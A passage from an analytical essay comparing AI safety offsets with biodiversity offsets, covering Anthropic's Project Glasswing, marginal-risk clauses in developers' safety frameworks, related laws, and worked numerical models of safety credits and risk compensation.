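Access to the model is less durable than the patches. When Mythos 5 was suspended in June, defenders lost access along with everyone else. On 26 June the government approved renewed access for some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. Defenders have no guarantee of access like the legal protection of a wetland bank's land.

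### Organisations outside the programme

About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, but Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best available tools. It chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to spread the gain. For example, one of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and the owners of those devices can benefit without having heard of Glasswing.

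The approach helps less when a hospital runs custom software or a small business rarely installs updates. It helps least when nobody maintains the software, because finding a flaw is then useful only if someone takes over the code or users replace it. By November, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports, or 29 per cent. Some of those reports were recent and some maintainers were probably just busy, but others may have gone unanswered because the project was abandoned.

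These users can take precautions that do not depend on a patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping thorough activity logs, both of which Anthropic recommends. If these measures are not enough, a clinic with abandoned software faces more danger from AI-assisted attackers and gets little benefit from the repairs. Even if the total number of successful attacks falls, the exchange then fails Barry and Cullity's test, which requires that nobody end up at greater risk.

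### Programmes at other developers

OpenAI's Daybreak, the programme behind its $1 billion pledge to defenders, is similar to Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* announced a limited release of a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to trusted defenders, and a project called Patch the Planet that helps open-source maintainers turn security findings into fixes. The security company Trail of Bits checks the findings and helps develop and test patches before maintainers review them. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, reviewers working on 41 open-source projects had identified 858 issues and produced 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143.

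That is about one accepted patch for every six issues. Anthropic has more patches in total but only one for every 60 possible flaws. The two companies chose different projects and count differently, so the ratios don't show which programme reduced risk more. They suggest that a developer can get a larger share of flaws patched by including a tested fix with each report.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, in which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, banks and security companies coordinate repairs with open-source maintainers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes Gold Eagle, a US government effort to coordinate the detection and patching of flaws. Such cooperation should produce more repairs, but in an offset account it would raise the same double-counting problem as jointly funded research.

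### Marketing, power and missing records

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He is also puzzled that maintainers patched so few of the flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a complaint that the model "smells overhyped" and that outsiders cannot test it. Epoch AI's review partly supports this criticism, since it could not establish a large jump in the ability to find flaws, but it rejects the claim that the model's abilities are merely hype.

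Anthropic has a commercial interest, because organisations that try the model on free credits may become paying customers. One reader of Schneier's blog quoted another blogger's complaint that reporting flaws without supplying patches "looks like pressure to pay for protection". That accusation is hard to sustain for open-source projects, whose maintainers receive the reports for free, though they have to do the repairs. The developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, considers the risks credible and thinks giving trusted teams extra time is a reasonable trade-off for the delay to everyone else.

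Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argues that Project Glasswing centralises power and risk. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost every well-known software project. That ability would give thieves more reason to steal the model. Anthropic also decided who could defend themselves first, although it later consulted the US government about expanding access. The people exposed to the risk had no formal say in either decision.

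There is good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, since publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger that contains a hash of each finding, which is a code computed from the finding's details. When the company later reveals a finding, anyone can check that it matches the hash. The ledger could give an AI offset scheme records similar to those that let researchers audit American wetland banks, but so far the records are inconsistent. About five months into the programme, Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, and the ledger's separate lists of public advisories did not match one another either.

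## Safety rules that count only the risk a developer adds

Project Glasswing set repairs against the danger from Anthropic's model. A developer can also balance its account by recording a smaller loss, counting only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what already exists or would exist without it. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model, or soon will, the developer's own model may add little risk, and the developer may conclude that it has almost nothing to offset. As with averted-loss credits in conservation, that conclusion can depend on a forecast of what others would do anyway.

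OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a document that describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the protections it applies when it finds them. All three frameworks now allow marginal-risk reasoning.

### What the three frameworks allow

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a section called "Marginal risk", which applies when another company releases a model with seriously dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it has rigorously confirmed what the other company did and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that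 the clause drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not attach the conditions above to this factor, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

The 2025 clause still seems to be in force, since OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its safety framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new framework was on the way. OpenAI had expected to update the old one before any model reached "Critical", its highest danger level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached that level for cyberattacks, but still classified it under the existing framework.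 Four weeks later, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was working on rules for the safety documents it wants before advanced training runs continue.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protection in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

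The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that Anthropic's systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, instead of just the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

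Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi summarises the excuse this promise is meant to prevent as "you should see the other guy".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, sets the fewest conditions. When the company decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also judge its protection against model theft adequate because that protection matches what others apply to similar models. It doesn't have to announce either judgement or do better than the developers it compares itself with. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety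 Framework v3.1* criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

All three companies use a fixed baseline when they first decide whether a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind compares the help a model gives an attacker with the help available in a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares a model with the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares the help a model could give a novice in making known biological or chemical weapons with the tools available in 2021. These baselines do not change when a competitor releases a model. A company considers rivals' models later, when it decides how much protection is enough, so it can classify a model as dangerous and still conclude that releasing it adds little danger.

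### Three developers who each add almost nothing

Suppose three companies, Cedar, Elm and Hazel, each release a model that could help attackers cause a catastrophe. The attackers cannot succeed without such help, and they need to defeat only one model's safeguards. They have a probability *p* of defeating each model's safeguards, independent of whether they defeat the others.

If three companies each release a model, and each model's safeguards fail independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one model's safeguards fail is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. Each company calculates its marginal risk by taking the other two releases as given, so it counts only the case where its own safeguards fail and both of the others hold, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*)².

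| Chance of defeating each model's safeguards | Total risk | Added risk each company reports | Sum of the three reports | Risk missing from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points | 50.0 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 2.7 points | 97.2 points |

In the last row, each company correctly calculates that its model adds less than one percentage point of risk. Yet a catastrophe is almost certain, and without the three models it would be impossible. When weaker safeguards raise *p* from 50 to 90 per cent, the total risk rises but the risk each company reports adding falls from 12.5 percentage points to 0.9, so a regulator who read only the reports would think the last row was the safest.

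Counting only models that are already public helps at first. If Cedar releases first, it adds 90 percentage points, Elm then adds 9 and Hazel 0.9, and the three figures sum to the total. But this rule gives each company a reason to wait for another to release first, or to claim that a rival was about to release anyway. The benefit also disappears at the next review, because once all three models are public, Cedar can point out that withdrawing its own would lower the total only from 99.9 to 99 per cent.

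OpenAI's clause requires the company to confirm that the other developer has already acted, so a forecast is not enough. The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition is harder to apply. Cedar, Elm and Hazel each cannot avoid the risks that the other two create, but the three companies together could avoid all of them.

Philosophers know this problem from cases where several people each do enough to cause the same harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes nobody worse off. On this view, Cedar's calculation is correct but does not settle whether Cedar may release its model.

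OpenAI's conditions deal with part of the problem. Suppose Cedar's safeguards stop 60 per cent of attackers, while Elm's and Hazel's stop 95 per cent. If Elm only had to stay ahead of Cedar, it could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 61 per cent. That would raise the total risk from 46 to 65 per cent, so the condition about overall risk should prevent it. But if Cedar publishes a model with no working safeguards, attackers can already get all the help they need, and either Elm or Hazel could weaken its safeguards without raising the total risk. The condition then lets a developer reduce its safeguards to just above Cedar's level.

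### When the reasoning holds

A defender of marginal-risk reasoning can use the same figures. If Cedar holds back alone, the chance of catastrophe is still 99 per cent, and Cedar has given up its income and its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protection, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

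This argument is strongest when the rival's model is already public and gives the same attackers the same kind of help. Anthropic made such a claim in June, saying that weaker models could find the software flaws that Amazon researchers had found with Claude Fable 5. Outsiders could test that claim by running the weaker models, which they can't do with an unreleased model that a competitor is rumoured to have.

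The rival's model must also stay available. A model with public weights will, but a company or government can withdraw one that runs on the company's own computers, as happened to Fable 5 that month. If a rival will catch up in six months, a developer that releases now is responsible for the extra risk during those six months, however little risk its model adds afterwards.

The reasoning also assumes that the developer's choice does not affect what its rivals do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Elm and Hazel would hold back if Cedar did, perhaps because Cedar's decision persuaded a government to act. If Cedar holds back, the expected risk is then 0.9 × 99, or 89.1 per cent. This is a reduction of 10.8 percentage points, twelve times the figure Cedar reported. A small influence on competitors can therefore change the risk much more than one model does directly.

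A developer that claims to be a careful leader also claims that its presence at the front makes the world safer. That may be true, but somebody has to show that the gain in safety is real and would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic's policy requires its reports to explain whether the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". When the company relies on marginal risk, the benefits it discusses can include its contributions to safety research and policy. This lets good done elsewhere count in favour of a risky model without any measurement to show that the two balance, so in offset terms the research remains "other compensation" rather than an offset.

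Anthropic says it will delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it says it will match or exceed their protection, again delaying if necessary.

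If Cedar, Elm and Hazel all made the second promise, each would have a reason to stay careful once the other two were. But none would have to go first, so all three could stay careless while waiting for evidence about the others. If one company refused to take part, that could release the rest from the promise. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

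### How the law treats each model

Under the European Union's code of practice, companies judge whether the risks stemming from each model are acceptable. The code allows one kind of comparison, in which a developer can do less testing on a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. But a recent reference model must itself have passed the full assessment, so a developer cannot test less by comparing its model with one that a rival released carelessly.

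The code also uses comparisons to raise standards. METR (2025), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and reads this as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. On this reading, the most careful developer's practices can raise what the code requires of the others.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European code and California's SB 53, is an example of how a company applies these rules. If the risk left after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures reduce it. The test does not mention what competitors have released. OpenAI keeps its older framework alongside this one, so a model with a safeguard relaxed because of a rival would still have to pass the newer framework's test.

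OpenAI decides for itself what level is acceptable. Judging each model separately also doesn't settle the baseline, because a company can still argue that little risk "stems from" a model if other models offer the same help. Google has signed the European code, and its framework takes rivals' models into account.

California's SB 53 is more specific about what a developer may leave out. It concerns the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard a danger because the same instructions are in a library book, but not because a competitor's chatbot provides them. If all developers of the most advanced models used that baseline, Cedar,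 Elm and Hazel could not cite one another's models as a reason to disregard a danger.

The phrase "materially contribute" may also help. When two fires merge and burn down a house, American courts have long tended to hold whoever started each fire responsible, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. A court could treat AI developers the same way, but that is a prediction. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. It sets no maximum level of risk and does not forbid a clause about competitors.

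New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

None of the three lets a developer subtract a reduction in risk elsewhere from the risk of its own model. A company that secured a thousand hospitals could not count that work when assessing its next model, except where the better defences made that model less dangerous to release. But the two American laws rely mostly on disclosure, so a company that wrote such an offset into its framework would mainly have to publish it.

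### Limits that apply to every developer

If the problem is that each company takes the others' releases as given, one remedy is an agreement that binds them all. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed one in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

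Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would measure progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

**perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)**

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity measures general ability, not harm, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in what later training had taught them about breaking into networks. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

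Such a rule would greatly reduce the total risk in the three-developer example. Suppose no company may release a model of this ability until attackers have at most a 1 per cent chance of defeating its safeguards. With all three models public, the total risk is at most 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent before. Hazel could not justify weak safeguards by pointing to Elm's, and no company could meet the limit by paying for good work elsewhere.

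The rule would not limit the total risk if the number of models grew. Ten models at the permitted level would bring the risk to almost 10 per cent, and a hundred to 63 per cent, if the chances remained independent. Preventing that would require either a limit on the total, as with a cap on compute, or a stricter standard for each new model.

The agreement would also have to bind every developer. If Cedar ignored it and released a model with a 90 per cent chance of failure, the total risk would rise above 90 per cent and Elm and Hazel could again argue that their safeguards hardly mattered. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and says that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company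 that broke the rules.

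## A tradable safety credit worked through in numbers

Neither the companies' frameworks nor the American and European rules let a developer offset a model's risk with a measured gain elsewhere, so the safety credit in the following example is hypothetical and all the quantities are invented.

A developer plans to release a model that would help attackers break into computer networks. A regulator estimates that the release will add 100 units of expected yearly loss, where one unit is $1 million. Expected loss is the chance of some damage multiplied by its size, so 100 units could mean either 100 attacks a year that cost $1 million each or a 1 per cent yearly chance of one attack that costs $10 billion.

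The developer may release the model once it holds enough credits. Each credit represents one unit of yearly loss that a seller promises to remove through a defensive project. Each project could remove 20 units, for example by replacing old login systems at a group of hospitals. A project has a 50 per cent chance of working and removes nothing if it fails.

### Ten projects or sixteen

Five projects would supply the 100 credits needed, but they would cover the loss only if all five worked, and the chance of that is 1 in 32. Ten projects would remove 100 units on average. If a regulator wants to be nearly certain that the gains cover the loss, the developer needs more than ten.

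The loss is covered whenever at least five projects work. With *n* independent projects, the chance of that is:

**chance of balance = 1 − (number of ways that 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 projects can work) ÷ 2ⁿ**

For 16 projects, 2,517 of the 65,536 possible outcomes have fewer than five successes, so the chance of a shortfall is 3.8 per cent. The last column of the table shows what happens if the projects all succeed or all fail together.

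| Projects | Credits | Multiplier | Average gain | Chance of balance, independent projects | Chance of balance, shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 50 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 10 | 200 | 2 | 100 | 62.3% | 50% |
| 15 | 300 | 3 | 150 | 94.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 320 | 3.2 | 160 | 96.2% | 50% |
| 19 | 380 | 3.8 | 190 | 99.0% | 50% |

A regulator that wants at least a 95 per cent chance of balance must therefore ask for 16 projects, a multiplier of 3.2. Moilanen and Kotiaho (2018), in *Fifteen operationally important decisions in the planning of biodiversity offsets*, treat the choice of that probability as part of defining no net loss. The term could mean balance on average, which leaves roughly half of the affected species worse off, or near-certain full replacement of every species, which takes a far larger offset.

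An average may be good enough for a large scheme. One developer with ten projects has a 17 per cent chance of falling at least 40 units short. But if 100 developers each relied on ten independent projects, the 1,000 projects together would usually come within about 6 per cent of the 10,000 units owed. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 3* (2025) also considers the scheme as a whole and recommends offsets large enough to make up for some failures. Pooling works only if projects fail independently and the rest of the scheme can absorb any single loss.

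### When every project fails at once

Suppose that all the hospitals install the same login software, so every project fails if attackers find a way round it. Sixteen projects then have a 50 per cent chance of removing 320 units and a 50 per cent chance of removing none. No multiplier can raise the chance of covering the loss above 50 per cent, because even a thousand projects would all succeed or fail together.

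Shared failure is a realistic worry in computer security, where many organisations rely on a few suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A new AI model could also defeat a whole class of defences at once.

Ecologists have the same problem. In a 2014 technical paper for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), Pilgrim and Ekstrom accept multipliers as a precaution against imprecise measurement but reject them as protection against an offset that fails altogether. Their better argument is that success is likely to be highly correlated across sites, for instance because every site depends on the same unproven restoration method. They also compare such an offset to a coin, because one toss does not influence the next, but the comparison is poor because a second toss raises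 the chance of at least one head from 50 to 75 per cent.

*How Much Compensation is Enough?* (2009), by the ecologist Atte Moilanen and colleagues, looked for a multiplier that would robustly guarantee a good outcome. *Faustian bargains* (2012), by Maron, Hobbs and colleagues, reports that the 2009 simulations showed that fully accounting for uncertainty can lead to multipliers too large for politicians or developers to accept. The IUCN paper mentions ratios above 100 to 1.

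Large multipliers have sometimes worked. Builders of Sydney's Olympic Park destroyed ponds used by a threatened frog, and a 19-fold increase in pond area made up for the loss. Laitila, Moilanen and Pouzols (2014), in *A method for calculating minimum biodiversity offset multipliers*, call this a rare example of confirmed success. The extra ponds may have helped because one could fail without the others failing. For Canadian fish habitat, by contrast, the required ratio averaged 6.8 to 1, but developers delivered 1.5 to 1.

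A regulator could reduce the risk of projects failing together by requiring different methods. Suppose a developer buys five projects of each of five kinds, for a total of 25 instead of 16, and projects of the same kind succeed or fail together. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one kind works, which is enough to cover the loss. But a market would discourage this variety. If replacing login systems is the cheapest way to earn a credit, most sellers will do that, just as American wetland banks chose the cheapest kind of conservation work.

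Insurance is another possibility, and some carbon schemes hold back a share of each project's credits to replace those of projects that fail. A shared failure would exhaust this reserve and trigger every insurance claim at once. The safest method, which is also the IUCN paper's preferred method, is to require the gains before the loss. If the regulator issued credits only for projects that had already worked, the developer would need just 100 credits. Sellers would have to start ten projects on average to produce them, and if the common software failed, there would be no credits to buy and the developer could not release the model. No multiplier would be needed, but someone would have to verify that each project had worked.

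### Gains that arrive late

A developer in a hurry would prefer to release the model now and produce the gains later. Offset planners often handle delay with time discounting, which gives a gain less weight the later it comes. England's formula does this.

Laitila and colleagues derive the smallest multiplier that balances a permanent, immediate loss against a gain that starts in year *t* and ends in year *T*. At a yearly discount rate of *r*:

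**multiplier = loss per hectare ÷ [gain per hectare × (Rᵗ − Rᵀ⁺¹)], where R = 1 ÷ (1 + r)**

With a 5 per cent rate, a ten-year delay and a permanent gain, the multiplier is 1.6. If the gain lasts only about ten years, the multiplier rises to 3.9. If each restored hectare also recovers only a fifth of what a cleared hectare lost, it rises to 19.6. *Simple Analysis of Biodiversity Response Functions and Multipliers for Biodiversity Offsetting* (2025) provides a spreadsheet and code for similar calculations.

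For the safety credit, the formula gives a multiplier of only 1.16 if permanent protection starts three years after the release. If that protection lasts only three years, the multiplier rises to 8.5. The developer could then add 100 units of loss a year forever in return for removing 850 units a year for three years. The credit would not protect people attacked in the tenth year, even though the discounted gains would equal the discounted losses. *Time discounting in biodiversity offsets*, a 2015 conference paper, objects that the method treats a present loss as comparable to a gain that nobody has yet achieved. It finds little justification for the rates in use and recommends opposing delay more firmly.

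Delay is one of several factors that raise the total. Moilanen and Kotiaho calculate a partial multiplier for each factor and multiply them together, and they think a credible total could easily be 10 to 1 or more. Suppose half of each project's gain would have happened anyway, which doubles the requirement, and a quarter of the remaining gain is lost because attackers move on to other victims, which offset specialists call leakage. The total is 3.2 × 1.16 × 2 × 1.33, or about 9.9. This slightly overstates the need, because outcomes average out better across more independent projects. A direct calculation gives 42 projects, a multiplier of 8.4. The OECD's *Biodiversity offsets* recommends such risk-adjusted multipliers, but a developer facing this one might decide not to release the model, which would avoid the harm.

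Discounting is least suitable for irreversible losses. Suppose the model also adds a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and the credits to offset this risk take three years to arrive. The chance of a catastrophe before they arrive is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent, and no later credit could undo it. The IUCN paper makes the equivalent point about extinction, since a promise of more habitat in future does not help a species survive a shortage now.

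Before anyone knows the outcome, a later reduction in risk can still offset part of an earlier increase. Suppose other causes create a 3 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. The release raises this to 4 per cent for three years, and then an extra-large purchase of credits lowers it to 2 per cent for the next three. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all six years is about 83.3 per cent, the same as without the release. This works in theory if the credits are certain to deliver. But the added risk comes first, so someone who dies of old age in the third year bears it and never benefits from the later reduction. The developer might also go bankrupt or fail to find enough projects after the release has already imposed the risk.

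### Whether anyone could measure a unit

The example so far assumes the regulator knows that the release adds 100 units and that a working project removes 20. In practice, the regulator would have to estimate both numbers. One shortcut would be to award credits for scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as truthfulness.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safetywashing* why this could go wrong. They combined the results of 12 general tests of subjects such as mathematics and common sense into a single capability score, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. In the table, 1 means that the two rankings are identical and −1 that they are reversed.

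| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
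| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Several safety benchmarks were therefore as closely tied to general capability as ordinary capability tests were. A developer could have earned credits on TruthfulQA by training a larger model without any additional safety work. If the larger model was also better at hacking, the developer would have received credit for the same change that made the model more dangerous.

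The models in the study, such as Llama 3, are long out of date, and the figures may not hold for current ones. A better score may still be valuable despite a high correlation, since a more accurate medical assistant may cause fewer accidents. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. But their results do undermine the use of scores to show additionality. One partial remedy is to compare the same model with and without a safety method. Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can be useful for comparing techniques on one model but mostly reflects accuracy when comparing different models.

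Even a good benchmark would measure the model rather than the damage in the world. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) comes closer to what a credit would need. Its researchers developed nine attack scenarios with the help of four cybersecurity experts and estimated the risk in each when attackers use little or no AI. Nine experts then estimated in a structured survey how much AI would help the attackers, giving a range for each estimate. Language models produced further estimates, which another expert checked for implausible values. The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw a random value for each quantity from its range to find the range of the total. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), draws on the literature on engineering risk and expert judgement.

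Multiplying uncertain estimates produces a more uncertain total. For example, suppose the yearly loss is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the chance of success × the damage per success, and experts are 90 per cent sure that each true figure lies between half and double their estimate. If the four errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the total runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times it. For the release's 100 units, that range is 25 to 400.

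If the gain from the projects is just as uncertain, and its errors are independent of the first set, a 95 per cent chance of balance requires about 7.1 times as many units of estimated gain as of estimated harm, before allowing for projects that fail. Some errors would affect both sides equally, though. If the regulator has overestimated the number of attackers, it has overstated both the harm from the model and the benefit of the defences. If three of the four factors are the same on both sides, the multiplier falls to 2.7. This is a practical reason for a like-for-like rule, because two estimates of the same kind of attack are more likely to share errors.

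The regulator would also need to choose a baseline for the release. A baseline with little or no AI gives the effect of AI as a whole, while the marginal-risk baselines in developers' frameworks could reduce the same model's 100 units to almost nothing. Even estimates of ability, such as Epoch AI's for Claude Mythos Preview, have wide ranges and include no estimate of damage.

The regulator could correct the estimates only slowly from experience. Suppose a group of hospitals normally suffers four successful attacks a year and a project is supposed to halve the rate. If the attacks occur independently, the hospitals would see two or fewer in about 24 per cent of years even if the project did nothing, so the regulator would need several years of records. For catastrophes, even ten years of records would be nearly useless, because a decade without one is likely whether or not the credits work.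 The chance of such a decade is about 90 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and about 95 per cent if the risk is half that.

### Safety gains that the developer uses up

Even if every project worked and the regulator measured everything correctly, the credits would leave total risk unchanged, because each unit of protection would permit a unit of harm. Safety work outside a credit scheme seems to have an advantage, since no release depends on it. But a developer may respond to better protection by building something more dangerous, which economists call risk compensation.

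A simple economic model, posted online by its author, shows how large the response can be. Outsiders do an amount of safety work *S*, and the developer then chooses a level of capability *C*. The developer's AI either is safe or causes a catastrophe that ends everything the developer values. The probability that it is safe is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values a safe outcome at *C* + *k* and a catastrophe at 0, where *k* is the value it places on life without the AI, compared with the catastrophe.

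The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximise:

**(C + k) × e^(−C/S)**

As capability increases, the value of a safe outcome rises at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer stops where these rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it builds nothing. Whenever the developer builds, the chance of survival is e^(−1 + *k*/*S*).

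When *k* is 0, the chance of survival is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, however much safety work outsiders do. If they double *S*, the developer doubles *C*. The exact percentage depends on the formula, but the same cancellation occurs whenever *k* is 0 and the chance of survival depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work, because the developer prefers one ratio and returns to it after any change in *S*.

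A developer with *k* = 0 thinks life without the AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, which is an extreme view. A positive *k* is probably more common, and safety work can then make matters worse. The last column below adds an upper limit on capability, set either by law or by the point past which the developer gains nothing.

| Safety work *S* | Survival if *k* = 0 | Survival if *k* = 1 | Survival if *k* = 1 and *C* cannot exceed 1 |
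|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 78% |

In the third column, a developer that would have built nothing starts building once the work looks safe enough. The last column resembles the history of flying. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Better safety made mass travel, and therefore more crashes, possible, but later improvements reduced the danger of each flight because passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot.

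The evidence from other activities is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect on ordinary roads, while studies of NASCAR races found a strong one. The difference fits the model, because racing drivers have far more to gain than commuters from going slightly faster.

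One reader objected that the model may not apply to AI, because developers were not holding back much for safety. If a company will build the most capable system it can regardless of danger, safety work cannot lead it to go further, so every safety improvement helps. This objection is weaker in 2026, because Anthropic's delay of the public release of a Mythos model and OpenAI's September pause show some restraint, which better safeguards can loosen. That doesn't show that loosening restraint cancels the benefit of the safeguards, and the model's author expects risk compensation to be only partial in most cases.

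A developer may need months or years to build the more capable system, and the safety work reduces the risk until then. Some safety work also helps far more at one level of capability than another. A defence that protects hospitals from today's models but would be useless against a much stronger one gives a developer little reason to build the stronger one. In the other direction, a developer may do less safety work of its own when outsiders do more, which the model also leaves out.

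In this model, inflated credits can increase risk simply by misleading a developer about how much safety work has been done. Suppose *k* is 1 and the true amount of safety work is 1, so a well-informed developer would build nothing. If inflated credits convince it that the amount is 2, it chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival falls from 100 to 37 per cent. By the same reasoning, a test that reveals how little a safety method has achieved could reduce the risk by persuading the developer to build less, even if the test doesn't make any system safer.

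### Research that brings a release forward

A related argument, also from online discussions of AI safety, is that research can speed up deployment by turning an unusable system into a product. For example, a household robot that occasionally killed babies would not sell. Research that stopped those accidents would help the robot's maker earn money, attract investment and build a more powerful robot, which might fail in different ways.

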